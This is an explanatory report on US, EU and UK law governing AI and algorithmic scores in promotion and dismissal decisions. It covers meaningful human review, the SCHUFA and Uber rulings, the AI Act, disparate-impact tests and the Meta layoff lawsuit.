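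Employers shouldn't rely heavily on this order, because it concerned SB 24-205 and the replacement law imposes different duties. Both Staney and Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, treat enforcement of the replacement as suspended, but lawyers disagree about whom the pause protects. Bloomberg Government describes the pause in general terms, while Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes an agreement not to enforce the law "against xAI". An insurer in Denver would want its own lawyer's opinion before assuming the pause protects it.

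HR Dive reports that xAI was to seek an injunction or amend its complaint within 28 days of Colorado adopting either implementing rules or a replacement law. If the period runs from the adoption of the rules, it ends on 17 December 2026. The challenge will need some new arguments, because the Justice Department attacked a law that held companies responsible for discriminatory outputs, and the replacement relies mainly on notice, correction and review.

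The federal government has threatened to pre-empt, or override, state AI laws but has not yet done so. President Trump's December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge these laws in court, but an executive order can't itself repeal a state statute. The White House followed the order with a proposed legislative framework in March 2026. Jenner & Block notes that attempts to pre-empt state laws through Congress had failed. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a further administration proposal in July singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed. The xAI case doesn't concern either of California's regimes.

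### What businesses and their critics want

Business groups' strongest complaint is about time. In September, AFSA (2026), a lenders' association, warned that companies might have as little as two months to prepare once Colorado finalized its requirements. It singled out human review, which needs qualified reviewers, training, access to primary evidence and a system for tracking cases. In the end, the attorney general adopted the rules 43 days before the law was due to take effect.

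In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply after final publication, or a grace period. Failing those, Crenshaw wanted staged deadlines that started with the most important duties, such as meaningful human review. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw objected that this promise doesn't bind future decisions and that the office had published no estimate of what compliance would cost. Both criticisms are fair. An employer can't train reviewers properly in six weeks, and rushed training is likely to produce the routine sign-offs that the law is meant to prevent.

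Businesses also object to how little influence triggers the Colorado law. The technology industry group CCIA (2026) contrasts Colorado's "non-de minimis" threshold with California's requirement that a tool replace or substantially replace human judgement. It warns that the lower threshold could disrupt routine employment decisions and leave companies with conflicting obligations in different states. The thresholds do differ, since a manager who reads everything and glances at a score is outside California's ADMT rules but faces a presumption in Colorado.

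Colorado's lower threshold makes more sense given how people respond to scores. In Wilson's hiring experiment, participants who called the AI's recommendations poor still changed their choices after seeing them. A manager can do enough to pass California's test while the score still shifts their judgement. Colorado starts by assuming that a score the manager saw had some effect. The drawback is that many harmless uses will need paperwork, though Colorado doesn't forbid any of them.

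The California Farm Bureau argued in *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) that SB 947 regulates "low-risk applications" and burdens employers with compliance costs and legal risk. But losing a job is a serious harm, even if the software that contributed to it is a simple tool that counts late arrivals. The objection is stronger for minor discipline, since the law doesn't distinguish between a written warning and a dismissal.

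Sen. Jerry McNerney presents SB 947 as a way to stop abuses as employers turn to AI to save money. His *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) stresses that employers would need human oversight and verification before using such systems to fire or discipline workers. Unions had earlier pressed for stronger protection, and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 7, the predecessor to SB 947. They have reason to find SB 947 weak, because it sets a $500 penalty and lets employers verify an output by checking it against its own inputs. A union can bargain for more, and the law lets a collective agreement replace its rules if the agreement explicitly waives them, sets out pay and working conditions, and protects workers from algorithmic management.

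The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay urged Colorado's attorney general to strengthen the rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the hearing on 26 October. Dana's position illustrates their general case. She can't challenge a score she has never heard of, and if only the attorney general can sue, her protection depends on whether the state chooses to pursue her employer.

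Both sides tend to treat human review as the most important duty, one because of its high cost and the other because of its expected benefits. But the evidence that reviewers catch bad outputs is weak. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, for instance, professionals followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one. Dana may benefit more from a notice explaining how the insurer used her attendance than from a second reader, because she already knows why she was away.

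## European and British rules on who made the decision

The EU restricted automated decisions about people years before California or Colorado did. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, from the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reproduces this wording and also covers profiling, which means using software to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, from their personal data.

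A dismissal has a legal effect because it ends a contract. A refused promotion leaves the contract unchanged, but may well be similarly significant because it affects someone's pay and career.

Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An employer can seldom use them to dismiss someone. Regulators doubt that employees are free to refuse when their employer asks for consent, and a company that has to cut ten people can hardly argue that an automated decision was necessary when a manager could have read the ten files.

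### What a reviewer has to do

Regulators established early that a company cannot escape Article 22 just by having someone click "approve". Mondaq's *ICO blogs on meaningfulness of human involvement in AI systems* summarises guidance from the ICO and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. Under that guidance, reviewers must actively check the system's recommendation, consider all available input data and any additional factors, and challenge the recommendation if necessary.

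Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) adds that reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. A manager who expects more blame for a mistaken override than for a mistaken dismissal has no real authority to override. The ICO also told employers to watch for reviewers who routinely agree with the output and can't show that they genuinely assessed it, because the law may treat their decisions as solely automated.

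Routine agreement with the tool is a useful warning sign, but an employer can interpret it only if it knows roughly how often the tool is wrong. If a tool is wrong about one employee in ten and its errors are independent, reviewers who catch every error would agree with fifty outputs in a row only about 0.5% of the time, so such a run would be very suspicious. If the tool is wrong about one employee in a hundred, the same reviewers would agree with fifty in a row about 61% of the time.

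### When the score is the decision

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) that a score can itself be an automated decision. SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, had given a lender a poor score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had reached the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

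The Court held that calculating the score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The Court reasoned that people would lose their protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it.

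The ruling matters to employers because it also covers ending a contract. If an outside vendor calculated Dana's score and the insurer drew strongly on it to dismiss her, the vendor might itself have made an automated decision about her, even though her manager signed the letter. The Court didn't set a percentage for "strongly", and it was ruling on loans, so national courts will have to decide how much reliance is too much in a layoff. If the insurer calculates the score itself, there is no third party, and the case depends directly on what the manager did.

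SCHUFA makes the manager's formal authority less important. A manager may have full power to keep Dana, but if managers at the company almost always follow the vendor's list, a court could still conclude that the list determines the outcome. California's test of relying "primarily" on an output raises much the same problem.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal closely examined a company's human reviewers when it decided three cases about ride-hailing drivers on 4 April 2023. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights* reports that Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that helps workers obtain their data, brought the appeals. Four drivers, three in Britain and one in Portugal, challenged Uber's closure of their accounts. Six British drivers sought data from Uber, and others sought data from its competitor Ola.

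Uber had told the four drivers that it was deactivating their accounts for fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, they lost significant income and had no personal contact with the company beforehand. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* adds that Uber called the decisions final and ruled out reactivation.

Uber said people had made these decisions. Its software flagged suspicious activity, and a specialist risk team in Kraków investigated under an internal protocol. Two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account, and a third would decide if they disagreed. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021.

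As described, Uber's procedure is stricter than the insurer's, where one manager has three minutes for each employee. The appeal court still concluded that the human involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had described its general procedure, but had not shown what its employees did in these drivers' cases or what qualifications and knowledge they had, and nobody had heard the drivers' side.

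The second reviewer may have added little if both reviewers looked at the same data. Speaking to the driver might have revealed an innocent reason for an unusual trip, and it would have given Uber something specific to show the court.

The Ola appeal concerned access to data, so it is relevant here mainly for what the court treated as a decision. WageIndicator lists what the drivers asked for, including a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and information on how Ola allocated journeys. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the court found that calculating fraud scores, assigning rides, setting prices and rating drivers could all be automated decisions. The court thus treated some scores as decisions in themselves eight months before the SCHUFA ruling. Drivers could therefore find out the logic behind these decisions and obtain meaningful human review if they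 objected.

Uber also lost its argument that trade secrets allowed it to withhold the explanation. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with the April ruling, plus €4,000 for each further day it did not comply. The order concerned two of the drivers, one in Portugal and one in Britain. In a 2025 case about another credit score (C-203/22), the EU's Court of Justice was slightly more favourable to companies. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

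### What the AI Act requires of employers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI tools and the organisations that use them, which it calls deployers. It puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. ADVANT Nctm's *ADVANT Pulse No 4* describes the employment systems in this category, which include AI for decisions on promotion and termination, for allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and for monitoring or evaluating performance. The Act treats these systems as high-risk because they may appreciably affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights as workers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 57*.

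The EU AI Act exempts some systems on its high-risk list that don't materially influence a decision, such as those that do only narrow preparatory work. It never exempts a system that profiles people. A promotion-readiness score does this by evaluating someone's work from their data, so its vendor can't use the exemption.

The European Commission's *Employment* classifies automated tools that match and rank job candidates as high-risk. The Commission also gives the example of a job agency whose caseworkers are there to review an AI ranking but may rely heavily on it to get through many applications. That system is still high-risk. According to Faegre Drinker's (2026) summary, the Commission's draft guidelines exempt a program that checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording and does not evaluate people.

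Dana's ranking may fall outside the Act because someone at the vendor or the insurer chose its three weights by hand. The Act defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs, and its introduction excludes software that only carries out rules set by people. The readiness score is almost certainly AI, because software derives its weights from five years of records. The insurer could therefore have more duties under the Act when it promotes a team leader than when it dismisses Dana, although Article 22 of the GDPR covers both decisions.

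If a manager asks a general chatbot to rank staff, the employer could take on the duties of the system's provider, which are much heavier than a deployer's. Article 25 of the Act can impose those duties on an organisation that changes an ordinary AI system's purpose to a high-risk one. An employer could argue that one manager's improvised question doesn't change what the chatbot is for, but it would be safer to tell managers not to use chatbots this way.

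The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, including employers. The most important here is to assign human oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. Employers must also ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. An attendance figure that counts medical leave as absence would probably not meet that requirement. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and must tell people when such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

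Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which governs how vendors design these systems, explicitly mentions automation bias. Vendors must enable the people who oversee a system to stay aware of this bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. A spreadsheet that shows only names and red cells would do little to help them do this.

These articles don't require the overseer to be the manager who decides. An employer could train two specialists in the personnel department, assign oversight to them and leave the line managers untrained. That might comply with Article 26, but if the specialists only monitored the tool and the managers followed its list, the employer could still be making solely automated decisions under the GDPR.

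### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU delayed and softened parts of the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It moved the duties for high-risk employment tools, including those in Articles 14 and 26, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The Omnibus did not weaken the oversight duty itself. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows the same wording in the consolidated text of 27 July.

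Employers may have much longer to comply when they use tools that are already on sale. The high-risk rules will apply to a system that reached the market before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. A system reaches the market when the vendor sells the first copy of that type and model. If a vendor starts selling a readiness score in 2026 and the insurer buys it in 2028, the insurer might have no Article 26 duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

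This exemption could leave many employees unprotected for years, though it may be narrower than it looks because vendors often change their machine-learning models. Courts may have to decide whether refitting a score to new data each year changes its design. An employer that relies on the exemption will need to ask the vendor about every major update.

The Omnibus also rewrote Article 4, on AI literacy. Since February 2025, Article 4 had required organisations to take steps to ensure that staff who use AI understand it sufficiently. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The EU says the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones.

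The weaker version, which applies now, covers all kinds of AI, not only high-risk systems. Employers must consider what their staff already know and whom the AI will affect, so a general course on writing prompts would be a poor fit for managers who use scores to choose whom to dismiss.

Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy* explains how the German regulator interprets the new article. Employers may choose anything from self-study to a multi-stage course, and nobody needs a certificate. The regulator recommends starting with the basics, then covering the particular tools and their risks, and then training people for their roles. It also advises employers to check whether the training met its aims, and warns that a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it results in harm.

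### Platform workers

If the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 had applied to the Uber drivers, Uber could not have let an automated system decide to close their accounts. Article 10 requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's account or contract, even if the worker has consented to automated decisions. The platform must also have enough people to oversee its automated systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them, and may not dismiss or discipline these people for doing so.

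Under Article 11, a platform that closes a worker's account must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. These rules address several of the Amsterdam court's criticisms of Uber, but a platform could still have an employee approve fifty closures in an hour and say that a human made each decision. National courts will have to decide whether that is enough.

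The directive covers only platforms that organise work, such as ride-hailing and delivery apps, so it wouldn't help Dana. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, and many were late. In August, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026) described progress across the EU as slow. The main provisions of the Czech draft were due to take effect on 1 January 2027, a month after the deadline. Germany was still drafting its law in May and did not plan to extend the rules to other employers, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). CMS's *From gig to guarantee* reported that Hungary had taken no steps to implement the directive.

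A directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country passes a law to implement it. In December 2026, a driver's right to a human decision therefore still depends partly on the country. Meanwhile, Article 22 of the GDPR applies throughout the EU.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. The government can also define by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

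The new rules, which took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*), make failing the test less serious. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the change, "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Under these rules, an employer in Leeds may let software alone dismiss an employee if the employer tells them about the decision and lets them respond to it, contest it and have a person intervene. Unfair dismissal law still applies.

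The Act is much stricter about decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. A company may not make a significant decision solely by automated means if the decision is based even partly on such data, unless it has explicit consent or a reason of substantial public interest that meets further conditions. If the insurer's system records Dana's six weeks as medical leave and feeds them into her attendance score, whether her dismissal is lawful under this rule could depend on her manager's involvement.

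The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft published on 31 March, gives the fullest account of what the manager must do. Reviewers need to be "suitably trained and qualified" to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. They must take the relevant data into account, have the discretion and authority to alter the decision, and step in early enough to affect it. They must do this for every decision, because if an employer checks only a sample, the rest are automated. The draft also tells employers to record how a person was involved, and lists promotion among the employment matters that can make a decision significant.

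One of the draft's examples is surprisingly lenient. A clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and a personnel manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO treats this review as meaningful involvement without mentioning whether the manager asked why the employee was late. That may be enough for a warning based on a simple count, but it would be a poor example to follow for a dismissal based on a score that combines several measures, and the ICO's own criteria require more.

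The draft also distinguishes a system that evaluates someone from one that only applies a rule set by a human, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. The software in Dana's case would probably count as evaluating her even if managers had decided in advance to dismiss anyone with a score below 40, because it turns three measures of her work into a judgement of her performance before any cut-off applies.

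None of this guidance is final. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the finished version will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, and ICO's *Technology* gives winter 2026 as its publication date. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September and has the same role and powers, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In a report on online advertising dated 13 November, the Information Commission (2026) still described the code as forthcoming.

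British employers need the guidance, because the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Employers also can't simply rely on EU rulings, since British courts may consider those as recent as SCHUFA but don't have to follow them.

### Where training is a duty

| Rule | When it applies | Training |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Since May 2018 | Not required, but useful proof that a reviewer was competent |
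| AI Act, Article 4 | Since February 2025, in weaker form since July 2026 | Employers must take measures to support AI literacy, at no set level |
| AI Act, Article 26 | From 2 December 2027, with exemptions for older systems | People who oversee high-risk tools must have the necessary training |
| Platform Work Directive | Once each country implements it | People who oversee automated systems must have the necessary training |
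| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Since 5 February 2026 | Not in the Act, but a criterion in the draft guidance |

For most employers in the EU, the only training duty now in force is Article 4 of the AI Act, which is also the weakest. It doesn't require a course, and the Act sets no specific fine for breaching it, although member states can. Breaching Article 26 will carry a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Employers designing training now would do better to prepare managers for Article 26, since a course that covers the tool's limitations and lets managers practise departing from its output should also satisfy Article 4.

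British employers have no equivalent duty. If their reviewers are untrained, a decision they thought a manager had made is likely to count as automated, in which case they owe the employee safeguards they never provided. Article 22 works similarly in the EU, except that the decision itself may then be unlawful. Uber could have used training records to answer the Amsterdam court's doubts about its reviewers' knowledge, but would still have needed evidence of what they did in each driver's case.

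## How a score becomes evidence in a discrimination or dismissal claim

Most US employees work "at will", so an employer can usually dismiss them because of a bad score, even if the score is wrong. To win a claim, an employee has to show that the dismissal or refusal of a promotion broke a particular law. A manager's reliance on a score can weaken one kind of claim and strengthen another.

### A manager who can't explain the reason

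Intentional discrimination means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability. Managers rarely admit to a discriminatory motive, so courts often use a three-step method from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). Suppose that Priya, a colleague of Dana's, applies to become a team leader. Her readiness score is 70, and the insurer promotes a man who scored 74. Priya must first show that she was qualified and that the company chose someone outside her group. The insurer must then offer evidence of a lawful reason for its choice. Finally, Priya must prove that this reason is a pretext, or a cover for discrimination.

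The score lets the insurer easily give a lawful reason for its choice, "he scored higher". Defending that reason is harder when Priya's lawyer questions the manager under oath. A manager who compared the two candidates' work can describe what the man did better, but one who looked only at the scores may not know what they measure or why four points should matter. If that manager then offers a new reason, such as "he seemed more of a leader", a jury may conclude that the original reason was false. The US Supreme Court held in *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000) that a jury can infer discrimination from a false explanation, though it doesn't have to.

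A poor explanation for a decision doesn't prove discrimination, and many courts accept a mistaken reason if the manager honestly believed it. An employer can therefore win even if the score was wrong, as long as the manager trusted it. The employer's position is much weaker if the manager used scores selectively, following those that favoured men and overriding those that favoured women. That pattern is better evidence for a woman bringing a claim than an error in her own score.

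A manager who followed the ranking mechanically, knowing nothing about the candidates, has a fairly good defence against a charge of bad motive. But using this defence means admitting that the score settled the decision, which helps an employee who challenges the score itself.

### A biased rating inside the score

An unprejudiced manager can still act on someone else's prejudice. Lawyers call any resulting liability "cat's paw" liability, after a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire.

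The leading case is *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and army reservist whose two supervisors resented his military duties. One gave him a disciplinary warning, and the other later reported that he had violated it. A personnel executive relied on this report, reviewed his file and dismissed him. The Supreme Court held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of bias to get an employee dismissed and that act is a sufficiently direct cause of the dismissal. The executive's review didn't automatically protect the hospital, because a review breaks the causal link only if it finds grounds for dismissal that don't depend on the biased report.

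Commentators have proposed extending this rule to software by treating the tool as the supervisor. No court appears to have done so in a reported decision. The main obstacle is that *Staub* requires a biased motive and an intention to cause the dismissal, and it is hard to attribute either to a formula.

The rule fits better if a person's prejudice entered the score through the data. Suppose Dana's former team leader gave her low ratings because of her sex, and a tool combined those ratings into her score. Dana could point to a person with a discriminatory motive, but she would still have to prove that he intended the ratings to cost her the job. That would be hard if he wrote them two years before anyone planned a layoff.

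*Staub* also affects how a manager should check a score. The audited claims files might provide independent grounds for a decision, since the team leader didn't write them, but rereading the ratings that produced the score probably would not.

### A neutral score with unequal results

An employee can also win without proving anyone's motive. *Disparate impact* means that a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group and the employer can't justify it. The Supreme Court recognised this kind of claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and in 1991 Congress wrote it into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination.

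The employee must identify the practice and show that it caused the disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer proves this, the employee can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally useful alternative with less effect on the group. An obvious alternative would be to divide Dana's claims by the weeks she worked.

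Managers' reliance on a score helps an employee who claims discrimination. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a nationwide class action by about 1.5 million women, partly because Wal-Mart left pay and promotion to local managers and the women couldn't identify a common way those managers used their discretion. If every manager follows the same score, employees could point to that as the common practice. If managers often override the score, employees will find it harder to blame it for the result, although Title VII lets them challenge the whole process when its parts can't be separated.

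A tool that only produces a promotion shortlist can also lead to liability. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates passed a written test for promotion, compared with about 80% of white candidates. The state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that this final result was no defence to claims by the candidates the test had excluded. An employer therefore can't excuse a biased readiness score by balancing its final promotions.

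Layoff scores led to discrimination claims long before AI. In *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), managers scored employees for performance, flexibility and critical skills, and added points for length of service. Of the 31 people laid off who sued or could have sued, 30 were at least 40 years old. An expert found that the scores for flexibility and critical skills, where managers had the most discretion, were most closely tied to who was laid off. The Supreme Court held that in an age discrimination case, the employer must prove it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

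Employees who win only on disparate impact under Title VII can get reinstatement and back pay, but not compensation for distress or punitive damages. These claims are therefore worth less to an individual than claims of intentional discrimination, and are more attractive when many people can sue together.

### Two tests of the same layoff

A hypothetical company with 300 men and 200 women uses a score to choose 66 people for a layoff. The score selects 30 men and 36 women, so the company keeps 90% of the men and 82% of the women.

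Under the four-fifths rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. In a layoff, an employer can count the employees it keeps as "selected". If it keeps 82% of one group and 90% of the other, the ratio is 82 / 90, or 0.91, which passes the guideline.

A significance test instead measures whether the gap is larger than chance would normally produce. If sex made no difference, the best estimate of everyone's risk would be 66 / 500, or 13.2%. The standard error, the typical size of a chance gap between the two groups' rates, is

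√(0.132 × 0.868 × (1/300 + 1/200)) = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points.

The actual gap is 8 points, about 2.6 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about once in a hundred layoffs. Courts often treat a gap of two or three standard errors as unlikely to be due to chance, so the company fails this test.

The four-fifths guideline is very lenient when an employer keeps most of its staff. If 90% of the men stay, the company could dismiss up to 56 of the 200 women, or 28%, and still pass, even though women would be nearly three times as likely as men to lose their jobs. If the company compares dismissal rates instead, it fails even with the original figures, because the men's rate of 10% is only 56% of the women's 18%.

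The significance test depends heavily on how many people are in the groups:

| Laid off | Retention ratio | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 300 men, 36 of 200 women | 0.91 | 2.6 |
| 15 of 150 men, 18 of 100 women | 0.91 | 1.8 |
| 1 of 10 men, 3 of 10 women | 0.78 | 1.1 |

If the company were half the size, each woman's risk would be the same, but the gap would no longer look statistically significant. In the smallest group, the company fails the four-fifths guideline, although the gap could easily be due to chance. A manager who checks only one department will often learn very little from either the significance test or the four-fifths guideline.

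Neither test shows what caused the gap. Suppose the company cut 30% of its claims department, which had 50 men and 100 women, and 6% of everyone else. It would have dismissed 15 men and 30 women in claims, and 15 men and 6 women elsewhere. The totals are the same 30 and 36, but men and women were dismissed at the same rate within each part of the company. The employees would then have to challenge the decision to cut the claims department so deeply, instead of the score that ranked people within each department.

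Employees can sometimes get layoff figures from the employer. If a US company asks people in a group layoff to sign away age-discrimination claims, federal law requires it to disclose the job titles and ages of those it selected for layoff and those it kept. A separate age-discrimination suit against Meta cites figures the company gave laid-off workers. According to Gizmodo, the suit alleges that Meta was 1.5 times as likely to lay off employees aged 40 and over as younger ones, and 2.5 times as likely to lay off those 50 and over. If Meta had dismissed 4% of the younger group and 6% of the older one, the retention ratio would have been 0.98, so a gap of this kind could easily pass the four-fifths guideline.

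### Who still enforces disparate-impact law

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The administration argues that the doctrine undermines meritocracy and encourages people to assume that any workforce imbalance results from discrimination (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI*). The order led the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination complaints, to drop cases it had brought for some workers.

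The order didn't repeal Title VII. An employee must still file a charge with the EEOC, usually within 180 or 300 days, but can sue privately if the agency declines to act. Employees have lost an agency that could demand a company's data and pay for the experts. A private plaintiff has to find a lawyer willing to bear those costs, which are high in a disparate-impact case over a scoring tool because it needs statistical work. An employer that relaxes because the government has withdrawn can still be sued by employees who can afford it.

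Several states also have their own rules. California's civil-rights regulations on automated decision systems took effect on 1 October 2025. They forbid employers to use such a system in promotion, dismissal or any other employment decision if it discriminates on a protected ground, whether intentionally or through disparate impact. They define a system as a computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one, which probably covers Dana's hand-weighted ranking.

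The California regulations also make an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, relevant evidence. A court can consider how good and recent the test was, what it found and how the employer responded. Testing may therefore help an employer less than the regulations suggest if it finds a gap and the employer ignores it. The underlying law applies to employers with at least five employees, and those employers must keep data from these systems for four years.

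Illinois HB 3773, in force since 1 January 2026, amended the state's Human Rights Act. It bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against employees in decisions such as promotion, discipline and discharge, and from using zip codes as a stand-in for protected groups. Employers must tell employees when they use AI for these purposes. The law covers any employer with one or more employees in Illinois for at least 20 weeks of the year. It defines AI much as the EU's AI Act does, so it may likewise exclude Dana's fixed formula while covering the readiness score.

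Employees can eventually sue under both states' civil-rights laws, but not under Colorado's SB 26-189. New York City's Local Law 144 goes further on testing by requiring an independent bias audit of some automated tools, but it covers hiring and promotion, not dismissal.

### Medical leave and the lawsuit against Meta

Dana's best claim in the United States may rest on the federal Family and Medical Leave Act (FMLA) rather than on group statistics. The FMLA gives eligible employees up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave a year for reasons such as a serious health condition. Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* explains that employers may not treat protected leave as a "negative factor" in an employment decision, including a layoff.

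In *Pagel v. TIN Inc.* (2012), a salesman who had taken medical leave lost his job over his sales figures. A federal appeals court held that an employer may have to adjust its performance standards so that they don't penalise the leave, though it needn't lower them for the time someone is at work. Dana can make this argument with the insurer's own formula, which gives her a score of 37 with the leave counted against her and 56.5 without it. The insurer could still win by proving that it would have dismissed her anyway, for instance because she would still have ranked in the bottom ten with everyone's scores corrected.

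Twenty-six anonymous Meta employees made a similar argument when they sued in federal court in northern California on 13 July 2026, according to Black (2026), in *Wave of the Future*. Meta had announced in April that it would lay off about 8,000 people, roughly a tenth of its workforce. All 26 plaintiffs had taken or sought protected leave, or asked for a disability accommodation, in the previous two years.

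Their complaint, which eDiscovery Today (2026) quotes at length, alleges that Meta used several internal AI systems to score, rank and select people instead of relying on managers who knew the work. It names an assistant called Metamate, "second-brain" agents that employees had trained, monitoring of keystrokes and activity, and dashboards showing how much people used AI. Employees on leave couldn't build up these scores. According to the law firm Holland & Hart's account of the complaint, one plaintiff says her AI-adoption score fell after her leave because the system counted her time away as a gap instead of excluding it.

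In the complaint, the plaintiffs' lawyers also claim disparate impact, arguing that recording absences as poor performance hurts women more than men because women take more pregnancy and caregiving leave. Ortutay and Olson count eight women among the plaintiffs who took maternity or pregnancy-related leave and four men who took parental leave. These counts don't test the claim, because the lawyers chose the 26 plaintiffs for having sought leave or an accommodation. A test would need the figures for all 8,000.

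Meta denies the claims. A personnel director declared that decisions were "made by human business leaders based on documented, neutral criteria", and the company said it didn't use employees' AI usage to choose whom to dismiss. Even if this is true, a leader who relied on a performance rating lowered by someone's leave would raise the same problem under the FMLA, with or without AI. One plaintiff alleges that a manager warned him he would be selected for the layoff if he took medical leave. If he can prove it, that threat would be strong evidence regardless of what software Meta used.

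On 17 July, Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs. He found "serious questions" about the merits, but said the plaintiffs couldn't prove how Meta had chosen people because "they were not in the rooms where it happened." According to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, he thought money could make up for most of their losses, such as health insurance and unvested shares. But because four employees on Meta-sponsored visas might have to leave the country within 60 days, he ordered Meta to explain why it had selected them.

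Meta argued in August that the plaintiffs could get everything they wanted through arbitration, the private process they had agreed to use for workplace disputes. In a filing quoted in MLex's *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees* (2026), the company said an injunction would set "a dangerous and unworkable precedent for business operations". At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick indicated he would probably refuse a longer injunction. He said the evidence so far didn't persuade him that the plaintiffs were likely to win, and that they could ask an arbitrator for the independent audit they wanted (Miller, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, 2026).

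Orrick's doubts about the evidence don't establish that Meta's account is correct. He had already said that Meta's witnesses would need to be tested in arbitration through discovery, the exchange of evidence between the parties. But arbitration is confidential. Wiessner (2026), in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is...*, quotes an employment lawyer who points out that even someone who proves a system discriminates can't share that with other employees. California's SB 947 will partly help from July 2027 by making employers justify how they used a system, but an employee will first have to show that the employer used one.

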